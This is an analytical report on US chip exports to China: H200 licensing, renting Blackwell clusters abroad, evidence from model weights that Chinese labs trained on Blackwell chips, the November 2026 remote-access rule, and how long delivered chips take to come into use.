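Chinese commentators have argued both for and against buying the chips. Supporters say that Chinese companies have enough ideas and engineers but too little computing power. Wang and Delach cite an article in *Securities Times*, a financial newspaper, that says the H100 and H200 are still better suited to demanding training work. They also cite a July 2025 interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which said that the chip then available to China couldn't meet the needs of trillion-parameter models. They identify that chip as the H200, but it was probably the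 H20, since the H200 was still banned.

Opponents fear becoming dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. They cite the H20, which Washington blocked without warning after Chinese firms had built systems around it. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December that companies would still have to worry about interruptions after the H200's approval. Nvidia's halt in November 2026 supports this argument. But chips that a company already owns keep working after new sales stop, although repairs and spares are a problem. The risk is therefore a good reason not to base a five-year plan on Nvidia, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a single delivery that could train a model within months.

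A related worry is that Nvidia would take customers from domestic chipmakers, who need large orders and feedback from real use to improve. This worry seems reasonable, because DeepSeek would have had less reason to write its Ascend libraries if it had had enough H200s.

The third objection is security. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that could allow spying or a remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that there were any, but Wang and Delach think the accusation also damaged trust in the H200.

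Opponents also argue that developers who write their next models for CUDA, Nvidia's software, will find it more expensive to move to Huawei's CANN later. Huang and David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, cited the same effect as a reason to sell the chips, because it would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

Beijing's compromise was to reserve the H200 for training, which domestic chips do worst. According to CNA, The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for this purpose. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference. This gives domestic chipmakers a large protected market while the laboratories keep some Nvidia chips for their most difficult runs.

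McGuire offers another explanation in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He calls China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing's limits on the H200, a much better chip, count against his reading, although Beijing could still have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

### Hong Kong's power limit

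A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips need

600,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kW = 750,000 kW = 750 MW

Hong Kong has 47 data centres with a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts, according to Hong Kong Free Press figures quoted by Tom's Hardware. They could power about 465,000 H200s if their owners removed every existing server, but they serve banks, telecoms companies and others who won't leave. One company's allowance, which the Financial Times puts at up to 100,000 chips, could need 125 megawatts, more than a fifth of the city's total.

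The 750 megawatts cover only the servers. Tom's Hardware gives the average PUE of Hong Kong's data centres as 1.62, which would raise grid demand to about 1,215 megawatts. Colossus needed more power per chip than the 10-kilowatt figure implies, and with the same power per chip as Colossus, the servers alone would need 834 megawatts.

Hong Kong plans to build a cluster of data centres in its Northern Metropolis area. It awarded the project to a Chinese operator, Range Intelligent Computing, in March 2026, and the first capacity is due in 2029. The H200s would be too old for frontier training by then, because their frontier lifespan would end in May 2028 even if it matched the longest of any chip so far.

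The 90-day run on 100,000 H200s takes nine million chip-days. Each month that 600,000 chips sit in storage, 18 million chip-days go unused, enough for two such runs.

### Refusal or inability

Hong Kong is short of power, but the chips' owners were looking for space in the crowded city only because Beijing's planning agency, the NDRC, had not let the chips into the mainland.

Mainland China could probably have housed many of the chips. The 75,000 Nvidia chips licensed to each of the largest buyers need about 94 megawatts, and VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia already has more than twice that. All 600,000 would need more than three times the campus's capacity, so they would have to go to several sites. China also had finished data centres that were short of tenants because chips were scarce.

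Prices also suggest that buyers had space and power for the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. This is about $112,000 per chip including its share of the server, four times the price IFP reports for a chip alone. Buyers with nowhere to plug in the servers would probably not have driven the price so high, though traders hoping to resell them might have. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the US rules allow. These need space and power too, so the companies presumably expected to find both.

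None of this measures absorptive capacity, because the chips never reached the companies meant to use them. It is still unknown how many of the mainland's finished buildings have the cooling and power for AI racks, or whether a Chinese developer could run one job on 100,000 new chips. The deliveries of 10,000 chips didn't test this either, because ByteDance had already trained on more than 12,000 Nvidia chips in one job.

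The first 10,000-chip deliveries came about eight months after Trump's announcement. xAI took slightly less time to go from its first rack to releasing Grok 3.

### What forecasters expected

Three American think tanks published estimates of what the exports would add to China's computing power. All three were conditional on large deliveries:

| Forecast | H200s (or similar) assumed | Expected effect |
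|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027 | more computing power in 2026 than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 |
| IFP, March 2026 | up to 1 million | about four times what China could make in 2026 |
| IAPS, 2026 | about 890,000 | over 250% more than China's projected 2026 total |
| Outcome by November 2026 | probably 20,000 to 90,000 | 6% to 25% more, by IAPS's ratio |

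The last row scales IAPS's estimate down in proportion to the chips delivered. It leaves out smuggled chips and any AMD chips that arrived.

McGuire assumed the most chips because he wrote before the January rule set a limit. IFP and IAPS calculated the limit accurately, and Washington did license about that many chips. But IAPS also wrote that hundreds of thousands were expected to be sold, which required Beijing's consent. It treated Nvidia's production plans and American licences as what mattered. IFP was more careful, using the phrase "if fulfilled" and noting that Nvidia had stopped production while it waited for Beijing.

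The estimates also make little allowance for the time between delivery and use. McGuire imagined four companies each receiving 750,000 H200s in 2026 and said that each could install its chips in a single data centre. China would have needed four such sites, each with about 940 megawatts for its servers, nearly as much as the world's largest AI data centre had in November 2026. The first building at Huawei's Horinger campus took 20 months, so even with Beijing's full approval, most of the chips would probably have spent 2026 in warehouses or in many smaller halls.

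IAPS uses DeepSeek as its example, estimating that the company would match xAI's Colossus 2 as of March 2026 if it had 280,000 H200s. Those chips would need 350 megawatts, and DeepSeek's own large site isn't due to begin partial operation before late 2027, so it would have to rent space. DeepSeek also isn't among the licensed buyers that EconoTimes names. IAPS also calculates that 100,000 H200s could let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. The calculation may be correct, but it describes inference, which Beijing wanted to reserve for domestic chips.

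McGuire's assumption that Chinese companies would use the H200s mainly for training fits the evidence better, since it matches the officials' instructions in July.

IFP mainly asked whether the exports would leave fewer chips for American customers. It calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which use the same type of memory. By that ratio, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 took the place of up to 187,500 B200s. If those H200s are now among the chips in Hong Kong, neither the United States nor China is getting any computing from them.

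### What the delivered chips are doing

Almost nothing is public about how the companies have used the chips that arrived. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent didn't answer Reuters' questions in November, and no company seems to have named a model that it trained on H200s from these deliveries. The July instructions suggest that the chips were used for training, but they show only what officials intended.

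Only one purchase has a named type of user. In October a Chinese university bought two H200 cards through a tender for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $66,000 per card, more than twice the price IFP reports for Chinese orders. Two cards are enough for small experiments but not for training a large model.

At 40% utilisation, a company with 10,000 H200s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in less than two weeks, or do as much computing as Llama 3.1 405B's training in about 111 days. ByteDance or Tencent could also use them to extend an existing cluster of H800s. If either company received its chips at the beginning of August and started training 19 days later, matching xAI's time, a run of Llama's size would end in December. After another six weeks of post-training and testing, the model would come out in early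 2027.

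## Renting Blackwell clusters outside China

A Chinese company can avoid both US export licences and Chinese import approvals by renting a cluster abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its data and code there and brings the trained model back as a file. Until November 2026, US rules seemed to allow this even for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell to China.

### What a renter skips

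The owner of a rented cluster has already arranged the building, power and network and got the chips running. The renter has to tune its CUDA code for the new chips, test the cluster with its own software, and copy its data across. At four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek-V3 was trained on take up about 59 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can copy in 13 hours.

The renter still has to run the full computation, and it needs engineers who can keep a large job running, because chips fail in rented halls too and repairs depend on someone else's technicians. Anthropic's deal for Colossus promised access within a month. If a Chinese renter got access that quickly, pre-trained for 90 days and then needed the six weeks that xAI spent on Grok 3's later stages, it would have a model about five and a half months after signing. At that point, a buyer who had to build a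 hall first would still be waiting for the hall.

Nobody can rent more than the existing halls hold, but in South-East Asia builders had been at work since the first export controls.

### The deals

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of top importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its limits on sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to how companies read an October 2023 rule. The rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but didn't specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Many companies concluded that it didn't.

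The largest deal with a published chip count is for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they would cost more than $2.5 billion, or roughly $70,000 each. By Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 and needs about 2.2 kilowatts. ByteDance's chips would therefore draw 78 megawatts and match the peak speed of about 90,000 H200s, which are as fast as H100s by this measure. Working together at 40% utilisation, they could finish the run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days. ByteDance had received only about 10,000 H200s on the mainland by November 2026, so the Malaysian chips could give it far more computing power than the licensed sales have.

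Other arrangements are harder to measure:

- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, ordered nearly $12 billion of advanced Nvidia chips on behalf of Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Outlook India summarises. The orders covered several hundred thousand processors, and Megaspeed's subsidiary rents space for servers in Malaysian data centres. The records don't confirm how many chips arrived.
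- Tencent has a deal with the American cloud company Oracle. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* mentions it as evidence that American companies could still rent chips to Chinese ones in mid-November 2026, but doesn't give its size.
- Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, used Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. He made the claim on 22 July 2026 and said that Moonshot had also acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell version.

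DeepSeek seems to have used smuggled Blackwell chips instead of renting them abroad. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) recounts a December 2025 report by The Information that smugglers installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited for the inspections, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. According to The Decoder, a US official later said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. Unlike a renter, a buyer of smuggled chips needs its own data hall, and technicians have to install and test the servers a second time.

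### Traces of Blackwell in six models

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The paper provided the first technical evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. It covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ling-3.1-flash from the payments company Ant Group.

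The method uses the random-looking starting values that software gives a model before training. The software generates these values from a single number called a seed. PyTorch splits this work among parallel threads on the chip, 2,048 for each processor core, and the number of threads determines where each value lands. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132 cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 threads the same values land in positions 1, 41 and 81. Some starting values, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text, survive training almost unchanged. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that reproduce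 the surviving values in each published model.

With that many attempts, some combination will match by accident. DePue calculates that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest results for the six models are between 49 and 1,385. When he ran the recovered settings on real chips, a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's values, and an H100 reproduced none. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

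This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips created the starting values, but it has several limits:

- A developer can create the starting values on one cluster and train on another. Huawei says its Ascend chips did part of V4-Flash's training, and the fingerprint can't confirm or exclude that.
- A later model can inherit the fingerprint of an earlier one. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so the six models probably represent five pre-training runs.
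- An AMD MI300X with only 148 or 152 of its 304 computing units switched on produces the same layouts. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash, because Nvidia and AMD chips round some values differently and V4-Flash's values match Nvidia's. For the other five he considers it very unlikely, since someone would have had to configure a whole cluster that way.
- The values don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access. A rented GB200 in Thailand and a smuggled one in Inner Mongolia leave the same traces.

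Outside checks of DePue's results were still incomplete in mid-November. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he doesn't name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code lacked the data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

### How many chips, and for how long

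Unemployment Labs estimates the size of each run from the amount of text the model was trained on and its number of active parameters, those used for any one token. It assumes the usual six operations per active parameter per token and 35% utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

The table counts months from December 2024, when, according to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*, Nvidia began shipping Blackwell machines. The training compute in the last column is based on the midpoint of each chip and time estimate.

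| Model and release | Months after first Blackwell shipments | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Length of run | Rough training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April 2026 | 16 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 6–8 weeks | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 16 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 2–3 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| MiniMax-M3, June 2026 | 18 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 2–3 months | 3 × 10²⁴ |
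| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 19 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 2–3 months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 22 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 2–3 months | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The chip counts depend on the assumed lengths. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that DePue isn't confident in the counts. Press reports also differ on cost. Financial Express quotes $200 million to $300 million for some of the clusters, while the report dated 12 November gives $150 million to $200 million for the largest.

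The counts are low partly because of the models' design. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, according to 4o4 AI. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion, so V4-Pro needs about a third more arithmetic per token. V4-Flash uses 13 billion.

The Information separately reported that DeepSeek had about 2,000 Blackwell chips in December 2025, close to the best estimate for V4-Pro. But V4-Flash started on a different version of Blackwell from V4-Pro, so DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of machine, perhaps in two places.

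### From Blackwell's launch to the models

The 16 to 22 months in the table overstate how long these developers took to use the chips, because nobody has published when they got them. Counting back from the release gives a better estimate. If V4-Pro's post-training and testing took six weeks and its pre-training two to three months, DeepSeek started the run around the turn of 2026. That fits The Information's report that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips for its next model by 10 December 2025. On the same assumptions, Moonshot began pre-training K3 in March or April 2026, 15 or 16 months after the first shipments.

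Moonshot had at least a few Blackwell chips by early June. It posted Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. Most of that model's weights come from Hopper chips, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, which are Blackwell chips. Moonshot may have tried the new chips on an old model before or during its first full run on them.

MiniMax and Ant Group each released a model with Blackwell traces two months after releasing one with Hopper traces. Two months is too short for a run of two to three months plus post-training, so both companies had probably started on Blackwell before they released their Hopper models. They lost little or no time switching, presumably because both chips run CUDA.

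Not every lab switched to Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all have Hopper traces. The method needs published weights, so it can't be used to identify what ByteDance trains in Malaysia if ByteDance doesn't release the model's weights.

### The American clusters are much larger

xAI was running about 110,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 by October 2025, only two or three months before DeepSeek probably began pre-training V4-Pro. The two companies were therefore close in time but far apart in scale, since xAI had around 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used. Even the top of the range for Kimi K3, 8,000 chips, is about 7% of that cluster.

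OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. According to a 2025 article by Ford, listed in the *‘AI hardware’ directory*, OpenAI's first Stargate site could hold up to 400,000 Nvidia chips. The site's 824 megawatts in November 2026 would power about 380,000 chips if it used as much power per chip as Colossus 2.

None of the five runs used enough training compute to count as a frontier run. K3 and V4-Pro used about a third as much as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and about 4% as much as Grok 3. These estimates cover only the final runs, and the developers probably had more chips for trial runs and for serving users. But Moonshot soon ran out of computing power to serve K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware. The Information reported in *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* that the company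 was looking for more Blackwell chips in July.

ByteDance's 36,000 chips are the exception. They would give a Chinese developer a cluster close to the first Colossus in peak speed, about two years after xAI switched Colossus on. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on all of them.

### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026, four days after DePue's report, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule on renting, which took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries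 under a US arms embargo.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 or H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 750 of those chips, which agrees with TechCrunch's figure, or about 300 Blackwell chips. The best estimates for all five runs in the table exceed the limit, MiniMax-M3's by less than a factor of two and K3's by a factor of about eight. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, on 512 H800s, would have stayed below it. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take almost five months on 750 H800s.

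The rule counts linked data centres together if they share computing or workloads, so splitting one job across several small sites doesn't avoid the limit. A company that rents 300 Blackwell chips from each of several unconnected providers may be within the limit, and could use the chips for separate experiments or for serving users.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad, so a foreign data centre needs a licence for the change of use if it starts giving a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing power. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf, which would otherwise have been an easy way around it. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

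Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A renter who started a 90-day run on the day the rule took effect would have just enough time to finish it. ByteDance can't rely on that grace period for Blackwell chips that hadn't reached Malaysia, because the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments already on the way have 30 days to arrive, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they report to BIS, but they still can't rent the chips to Chinese customers above the limit without a licence.

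The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media, although *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) notes that companies have to report using the exemption. ByteDance could therefore use rented chips to rank TikTok videos and move other chips to training. A provider would also have trouble telling from outside whether rented chips were being used for recommendations or training.

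The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS now holds that the 2023 rule already barred renting to Chinese companies, so past deals may also have been violations. But BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A provider could challenge the rule in court, but one that depends on Nvidia for its next chips has good reason to comply.

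Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. A week earlier, Chinese officials had warned that more limits on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

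Unless BIS grants licences, Chinese developers lose the only apparently legal way to use large numbers of Blackwell chips, in the same week that Nvidia halted its H200 shipments. The rule does not affect Blackwell chips already in China, which reportedly include DeepSeek's. A developer without such chips has to go back to older Nvidia chips or to Ascend, and again needs its own data hall.

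## Comparing the cases: how far the delays spread out a jump

A Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster abroad has to find a powered hall at home, connect its chips and train on them. The table gives the dates of these steps for nine of the earlier cases. Several are estimates, and "unknown" means nobody has published a date.

| Case | Chips | Delivery to energised chips | From there to the start of a run | From there to release | What took longest |
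|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | 100,000 H100s | under 3 weeks for the first, 2 months for all | none, training began in the first hall | 7 months | pre-training |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 3 months for the second 100,000, by xAI's count | unknown | 5 months, counted from the last chips | unclear, probably preparing the RL |
| DeepSeek, V3 | 2,048 H800s | unknown | at least 8 months after delivery | 2 to 6 months | developing methods |
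| DeepSeek, R1 | 512 H800s | already running | unknown | 12 days to 5 months | unclear |
| DeepSeek, R2 | Ascends, number unknown | unknown | under 7 months of attempts | no completed run | software |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 2,000–4,500 Blackwells (estimates differ) | unknown | 15–16 months after Blackwell's first shipments | 3 to 4 months | probably getting the chips |
| Local computing centres | often about 100 H200s' worth each | unknown | mostly never | none | size, skills and customers |
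| Microsoft, 2025 | unknown | still waiting in late 2025 | – | – | powered buildings |
| H200s licensed in 2026 | 600,000 in Hong Kong, 20,000–90,000 on the mainland | unknown | unknown | no model named by November 2026 | Beijing's approval |

The wait in the V3 row is a minimum because it is counted from the last date on which DeepSeek could legally buy its H800s. The wait in the K3 row is a maximum because it is counted from Nvidia's first Blackwell shipments, and Moonshot probably got its chips later.

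### Where the cases agree and differ

The three companies that pre-trained a new model took two to seven months from the start of the run to the release. The time before the run varied much more, from nothing at Colossus to more than eight months at DeepSeek, and the cause differed in nearly every case. Installation was never the slowest step, since technicians could fill a hall within weeks or a few months once it had power and cooling.

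The number of chips doesn't explain the differences either. DeepSeek took at least 14 months to turn 2,048 chips into V3, about twice as long as xAI took with 100,000. xAI was repeating on a larger scale what it had recently done with Grok 2, which R&D World says was trained on 8,000 chips. It also bought a standard Nvidia network, which Nvidia says maintained 95% data throughput while training Grok. DeepSeek was inventing new methods and tested each one on small models first.

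Of the four cases without a finished model, only R2 is known to have reached a training run. The other three got stuck over buildings, customers or permission. A failed run on a working cluster would probably stay secret, so the table may understate the risk of failure in the last steps.

These differences spread out a jump even if each buyer uses all its chips at once. If xAI and DeepSeek had received their chips on the same day, their models would still have come out more than six months apart.

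### A model of chips coming into use

Suppose a large delivery arrives on one day and technicians power up the chips at a steady rate of r chips a month. The developer wants as much training compute as possible by a deadline T months after delivery.

If the run can't take in new chips once it has started, the developer has to choose a starting time s. By then r × s chips are running, and they work for the remaining T − s months:

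compute = r × s × (T − s)

Starting early gives few chips, and starting late leaves little time. The derivative with respect to s is r × (T − 2s), which is zero at s = T/2. The best run therefore starts halfway to the deadline and collects

r × T/2 × T/2 = rT²/4

If the run can add chips as technicians energise them, it starts at once. The number of chips rises from zero to rT, so on average rT/2 chips work for all T months, and the total is rT²/2 chip-months, twice as much as the best run on a fixed number of chips. Pre-training on a growing cluster is hard to engineer, but reinforcement learning comes close to this case because its generators work independently. The developer in this model waits for more of the same chips, not for better ones as in the 1/g rule on run length.

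The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong make a good test of the model. At Colossus' power per chip they would need 834 megawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put the first Colossus at about 300 megawatts with roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer chips, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which would make it about 780. At 40% utilisation, one H200 does about 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. The chips could come into use in three ways:

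- **Halls ready.** The buyers have enough powered space at six sites, and each site installs chips at xAI's pace of 100,000 in two months. Together they energise 300,000 a month and finish in month 2.
- **Halls built at Colossus's speed.** One builder at a time converts a site and fills it with 100,000 chips in four months, or 25,000 a month. xAI's 200,000 chips in 276 days come to 22,000 a month. The planned expansion of VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia would make room for about 29,000 H200s a month.
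- **Halls built in one to two years.** Nothing runs for 12 months, and then 50,000 chips a month come into use until month 24. This follows the usual lead time for a data centre, and xAI says the estimate it first received for Colossus was also 24 months.

The table gives the energised chips and the cumulative training compute, assuming that the work can take in chips as they become ready.

| Assumption | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
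|---|---|---|---|
| Halls ready | 600,000 chips, 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 600,000 chips, 6.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 600,000 chips, 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Halls built at Colossus's speed | 150,000 chips, 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 300,000 chips, 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 600,000 chips, 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Halls built in one to two years | none | none | 600,000 chips, 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

After six months, buyers with data halls ready have nearly seven times as much compute as buyers who build at Colossus's speed. After two years, all three groups have the same number of working chips, but the slowest group has done about a quarter as much training as the fastest.

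A single training run could use only part of the FLOP total. If chips couldn't be added midway, the largest run within six months at Colossus's speed would start in month 3 on 75,000 chips and use 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than Grok 3. The chips would also be divided among several companies. The largest Nvidia licences in 2026 were for 75,000 chips each, again enough for 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 90-day run. Any model would come out at least several weeks after its run ended, because of post-training and testing.

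The model overestimates the number of chips running in the early months, because halls open in blocks rather than one chip at a time. More than three months after construction began, xAI had only about 25,000 chips running, while the model's steady rate of 25,000 a month implies over 75,000. Over the nine months to February 2025, the model's estimate for xAI is about one million chip-months. The real figure was probably between 540,000 and 690,000, depending on when the second 100,000 chips came into use.

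### Which input matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting point is the Colossus-speed case after 12 months, with 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Change | FLOP after 12 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million chips arrive instead of 600,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | none |
| Utilisation is 30% instead of 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | −25% |
| The first hall opens 3 months later | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | −44% |
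| The first hall opens 6 months later | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | −75% |
| Two builders work in parallel | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | +100% |
| Four builders work in parallel | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | +200% |

Doubling the delivery adds nothing in the first two years, because 600,000 chips are already more than the builder can house. If the halls were ready, it would double the compute. The size of an inflow is therefore nearly irrelevant unless there is spare space, in which case it is the most important number.

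The opening of the first hall matters even more for the date of the first large run, because each month of delay in opening it delays the run by a full month. At 25,000 chips a month, a job that adds chips as they become ready reaches 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 4.9 months. At half that rate, it takes 6.9 months, because the time grows only with the square root of the slowdown.

Because the H200 is already aging, a late start leaves less time to use it for frontier training. If Beijing let all the chips in at the start of January 2027, the Colossus-speed case would have 225,000 running by October, when the median frontier life of an H200 ends. Halls that took one to two years to build would start opening in January 2028, four months before the end of the longest frontier life so far.

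### Replacing older chips in existing halls

A buyer can avoid building a hall by replacing older chips in one it already has. This works best when the new chips are H20s. According to Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*, an H20 draws 400 watts, while an H100 or H200 draws 700. Both the H20 and the H100 go into servers of eight, with links of 900 gigabytes a second.

The article's table lists the H100 at 495 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which would make it 3.3 times as fast as the H20. That looks like a misprint, because Nvidia's specifications imply twice that speed and a ratio of 6.7.

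SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek owned 30,000 H20s. The electricity needed to run them would run about 17,000 H200s if the rest of the server uses power in proportion to the power its chips use, or about 23,000 if the processors, fans and network cards draw the same power in both kinds of server. Replacing the H20s with H200s would raise the hall's peak speed by a factor of 3.8 to 5.1.

Replacing other chips gains less:

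| Chips removed | Peak 16-bit speed from the same power after the swap |
|---|---|
| H20 | 3.8 to 5.1 times |
| A800 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| H800 | no change |

The A800 row uses that chip's 400-watt rating, and the Ascend row compares Colossus with Epoch AI's estimates for the VNET and Horinger campuses. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H200 and draws about the same power, so replacing H800s with H200s would bring only faster links and more memory.

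Nobody seems to have published how long such a swap takes at scale. The new servers fit the old kind of rack, so it could take about as long as installation at Colossus, where the first hall was training in under three weeks. But an H200 server gives off about a third more heat than an H20 server, so a hall with weak cooling would have to leave some rack space empty. Faster chips also exchange results more often, so a network sized for H20s could slow them down. If the H20s were serving users, the company would have to move that work first. It could send the old cards to one of the underused computing centres, where their large memory would be useful for running models.

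Swapping out installed chips probably can't by itself make room for a delivery as large as the Hong Kong stock. Fitting 600,000 H200s this way would mean removing between 790,000 and 1.05 million H20s, at least 26 times as many as DeepSeek is estimated to have. A single buyer with 75,000 H200s would need to remove between about 99,000 and 131,000 H20s. A company could also put the new chips in halls that are finished but empty, and China seems to have many of those.

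### Would a jump be gradual or sudden?

Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in The Washington Times (2026) that the effect would be gradual. He says China's main constraints are now reliable electricity, data centres, cooling, networks and organisations' ability to integrate AI into their work, rather than access to a particular chip. He calls these "slow, capital-intensive challenges that no single processor can meaningfully accelerate."

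Microsoft's chips without power, R2's software trouble and the idle computing centres all fit Hsu's argument. In each case the owner or user had chips but lacked something else. But Hsu writes mostly about deploying AI in factories, government and the military, which needs many chips in many places. He accepts that withholding chips like the H200 delays China in the short run, and he gives no figures for how long any of the other obstacles takes to overcome.

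His explanation of the H200 episode is weaker. He writes that Beijing showed little enthusiasm for the chips because Washington could cut off the supply again. That may be right about the government, but Chinese companies were keen to buy and reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. Those chips would need about 2.8 gigawatts at Colossus' power per chip.

ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* reports that ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026. At $27,000 each, that would buy about 530,000 H200s, which would draw roughly 740 megawatts. Either ByteDance expected to have enough data center capacity to run them, or it wanted to stockpile chips while it could, as Chinese companies did in 2023.

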